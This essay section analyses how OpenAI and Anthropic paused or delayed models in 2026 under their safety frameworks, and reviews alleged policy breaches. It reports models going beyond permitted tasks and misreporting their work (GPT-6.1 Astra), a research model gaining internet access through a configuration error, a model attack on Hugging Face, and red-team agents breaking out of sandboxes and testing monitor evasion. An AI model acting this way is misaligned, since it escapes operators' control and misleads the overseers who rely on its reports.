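The Critical threshold cannot have caused this pause, because OpenAI first concluded on the evening of 6 August that Astra might have reached it. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports his remark together with the Astra announcement, which makes the two slowdowns easy to confuse.

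OpenAI later described the pause as acting on its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. The commitment doesn't specify a capability level, so OpenAI decides case by case when it applies.

A further slowdown came when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused all internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A model meets the threshold if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

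Some of the new measures clearly followed from the rating. On 7 August, OpenAI extended its new monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so capability research waited longer. ARC Evals had expected a threshold to affect a developer's priorities in this way.

The incident and the rating are harder to separate for the largest RL run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. If the largest run had been ready to start on 20 July, it was delayed by 39 days. OpenAI has not published the original start date, and the run might have begun after 20 July anyway.

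On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said its safeguards were good enough for release, which began two days later. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", first because everything had paused after the attack and then because OpenAI had taken more time to make the launch safe. The spokesperson did not mention the threshold when explaining the delay.

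OpenAI's evidence for releasing Astra was encouraging but limited. In a test of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5 per cent. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI had therefore probably corrected a known problem, but a model can behave well in a test built around one incident and still misbehave in other situations.

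The company therefore limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, including the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Stricter safeguards also hinder defenders. Hugging Face had turned to an open Chinese model while responding to the attack because Anthropic's models refused to help.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development of Critical models depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra under the new controls while it was investigating. It could argue that it had not yet determined that the model was Critical, and that the controls counted as the safeguards it had promised to specify. But by the time it confirmed the rating, 25 days after its first announcement, it had already declared the safeguards sufficient, so it never began the full halt that the framework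 describes.

Outside pressure probably played a smaller part. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, and nobody is known to have ordered OpenAI to wait. However, the administration was then designing a process for evaluating models before release, which gave every developer a reason to look careful.

### The September stop and the shelved model

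OpenAI's next halt came in September, when it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in some cases, and the company repaired the weaknesses and restricted network access further. It reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors. These tests provide useful evidence about the weaknesses the agents found, but a more capable model might find others.

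Only OpenAI itself judged that it could resume frontier AI training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the vulnerabilities they found in their review.

OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company added that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This cost is plausible, since an idle research cluster is expensive and competitors kept working. If the largest RL run lost 39 days in the summer and 11 in September, the two pauses delayed it by about seven weeks in total. But OpenAI could still sell finished products. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports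 that it introduced two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before 28 September, while training was paused.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform without asking for further instructions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

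OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed a standard for behaviour, not because it reached a capability threshold. OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra even though it was already Critical in cybersecurity. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the behaviour standard as an especially high bar for models that reach users. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the reports did not name them. OpenAI had not published a pass mark in advance, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

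OpenAI probably did not shelve the model mainly for commercial convenience, because it announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want a new product to show. But a model that misreports its own work would also have annoyed customers, so OpenAI probably had both safety and business reasons to shelve it. The decision stopped the model's release, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that autumn.

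OpenAI next applied the Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. It released the model on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to all approved members of the same programme over the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Firefox's maker had begun to fix them. OpenAI announced no pause in development this time. Two months after Astra, it apparently treated a Critical rating as a reason to choose users carefully, since it already had safeguards for models at that level.

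### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest known delay was over cyber operations, a danger for which it had no threshold. It held back its Mythos model from general sale from February to June 2026, then released what Axios describes as a safer version of its most cyber-capable model. The product manager responsible called the release "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its policy that same February, so the policy did not require the delay.

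Such choices make Anthropic's conduct hard to predict from its policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside.

When OpenAI announced its RL pause in August, Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. These measures were narrower than OpenAI's pause, but they make Anthropic's earlier statement look too confident. Security incidents, which every major AI laboratory had recently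 reported, were again the likely cause.

Anthropic disclosed in its share filing of 26 October that it would delay pretraining of its next flagship model. Two weeks later it declared to investors that it had met its AI-research threshold, and twenty days after that Amodei announced that pretraining would wait until January. The declaration therefore did not cause the delay, although the same expectations about AI research may have influenced both decisions.

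Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the security and safety standards it had to meet before training its next generation of models. Amodei did not attribute the delay to an incident. The company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Before using major new algorithms in training, it also planned to assess whether they would make models harder to monitor.

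Those standards amount to a condition on training, but Anthropic did not publish them in enough detail for outsiders to check whether it had met them. Although Anthropic gave a start month, it described the delay as at least six weeks, which allowed for the longer wait that a conditional standard would require if the work was unfinished.

A six-week delay matters because, as Amodei pointed out, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches admits that this is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

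The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, so critics have suspected it was made for publicity. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, given the earlier filing, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company could still have timed the announcement to draw attention to the delay.

Amodei also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News. Tech Trenches reports that the pause covers some newer models and lasts until Anthropic's misuse filters improve. One of Anthropic's unreleased November models had scored well above Fable 5.2 on its capability index, so the company did have something to hold back. But it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and having these new products to sell made the pause less costly, as with OpenAI's September stop.

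Google is not known to have stopped training in a comparable way in 2026. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, although it restricted access at first. This supports OpenAI's complaint about the disadvantage of acting alone.

### Alleged breaches

Critics have several times accused companies of breaking their policies. Most of these disputes concern promises that a company had changed, delayed or interpreted in its own favour.

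One dispute concerns Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete argued that Anthropic broke this promise with Claude Opus 4, which it released under ASL-3 without a full definition of ASL-4. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that its October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered the tests that would warn of those thresholds, which the new policy did not describe in detail.

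Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025, because it had withdrawn the promise seven months before it would have had to keep it. But the promise was meant to ensure that the company knew where the next limit was before approaching it. Anthropic's public list of changes did not highlight the removal, so readers who relied on the list could easily have missed it. A marked-up copy linked from the same page did discuss it.

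A related complaint is that Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirement on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the standard, to exclude more insiders from the threats it covered. Even if Anthropic was right that theft by insiders was the lesser danger, the timing means outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met the original requirement.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later, and that first report was short. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, that the early version was experimental, and that it publishes reports when a model becomes generally available. This distinction is hard to defend when millions of people can use the experimental version. The public also learned only after the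 release that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the cyber warning level.

In early 2025, OpenAI released its research assistant, Deep Research, about three weeks before publishing the safety report for it. In April, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI may have been right that GPT-4.1 posed no new danger. But this exemption lets the company choose which models outsiders can check, and a short report would have taken little work.

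The most serious allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Once a model reached High in cybersecurity, the framework called for protection against the model's own misbehaviour as well as against malicious users. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. It said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

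OpenAI may have described its original intention accurately. But it discovered the ambiguity when the stricter reading would have required more work before a release, and it chose the looser one. Later events made that choice look worse. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that before the Hugging Face attack it had not monitored all training runs and other uses of its models that involved tools. The attack was a failure to contain a model's own misbehaviour, which is the danger the disputed requirement addressed. But a different model carried out the attack five months later, so the missing safeguards might not have prevented it.

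California's later suit over the attack does not depend on the disputed sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Cases that fit ARC Evals' description

Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent fit ARC Evals' idea that a developer may continue if its protections are good enough. In both cases, a test gave a worrying result, and the company applied safeguards it had promised in writing and continued. Anthropic's late change to its security requirement makes Claude Opus 4 a weaker example. Neither case shows that the company would have stopped without adequate safeguards, because each company considered its safeguards adequate by the release date.

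The Astra case is the closest match to a conditional stop. OpenAI had written the threshold in advance, its tests suggested that a model might have reached it, and within a day the company paused the work that did not meet stricter controls. It acted before it was certain and before any known harm from Astra. But only some work stopped, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. The attack on Hugging Face had already started a slowdown, so we can't tell how much the threshold alone would have delayed Astra.

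OpenAI's standard did not protect against the attack in time. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had reached only the High level, where OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before release. The damage occurred during internal testing, so a rule that applied only at release could not prevent it. OpenAI stopped afterwards, as a careful company should, but a conditional standard is meant to make a company stop before the damage occurs.

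Anthropic's six-week delay resembles ARC Evals' example in a different way, because the company put off a more capable model to improve its protection against theft. No published threshold required the delay, which came nine months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop. The delay shows that a leading developer can postpone a large training run for security and stay in business.
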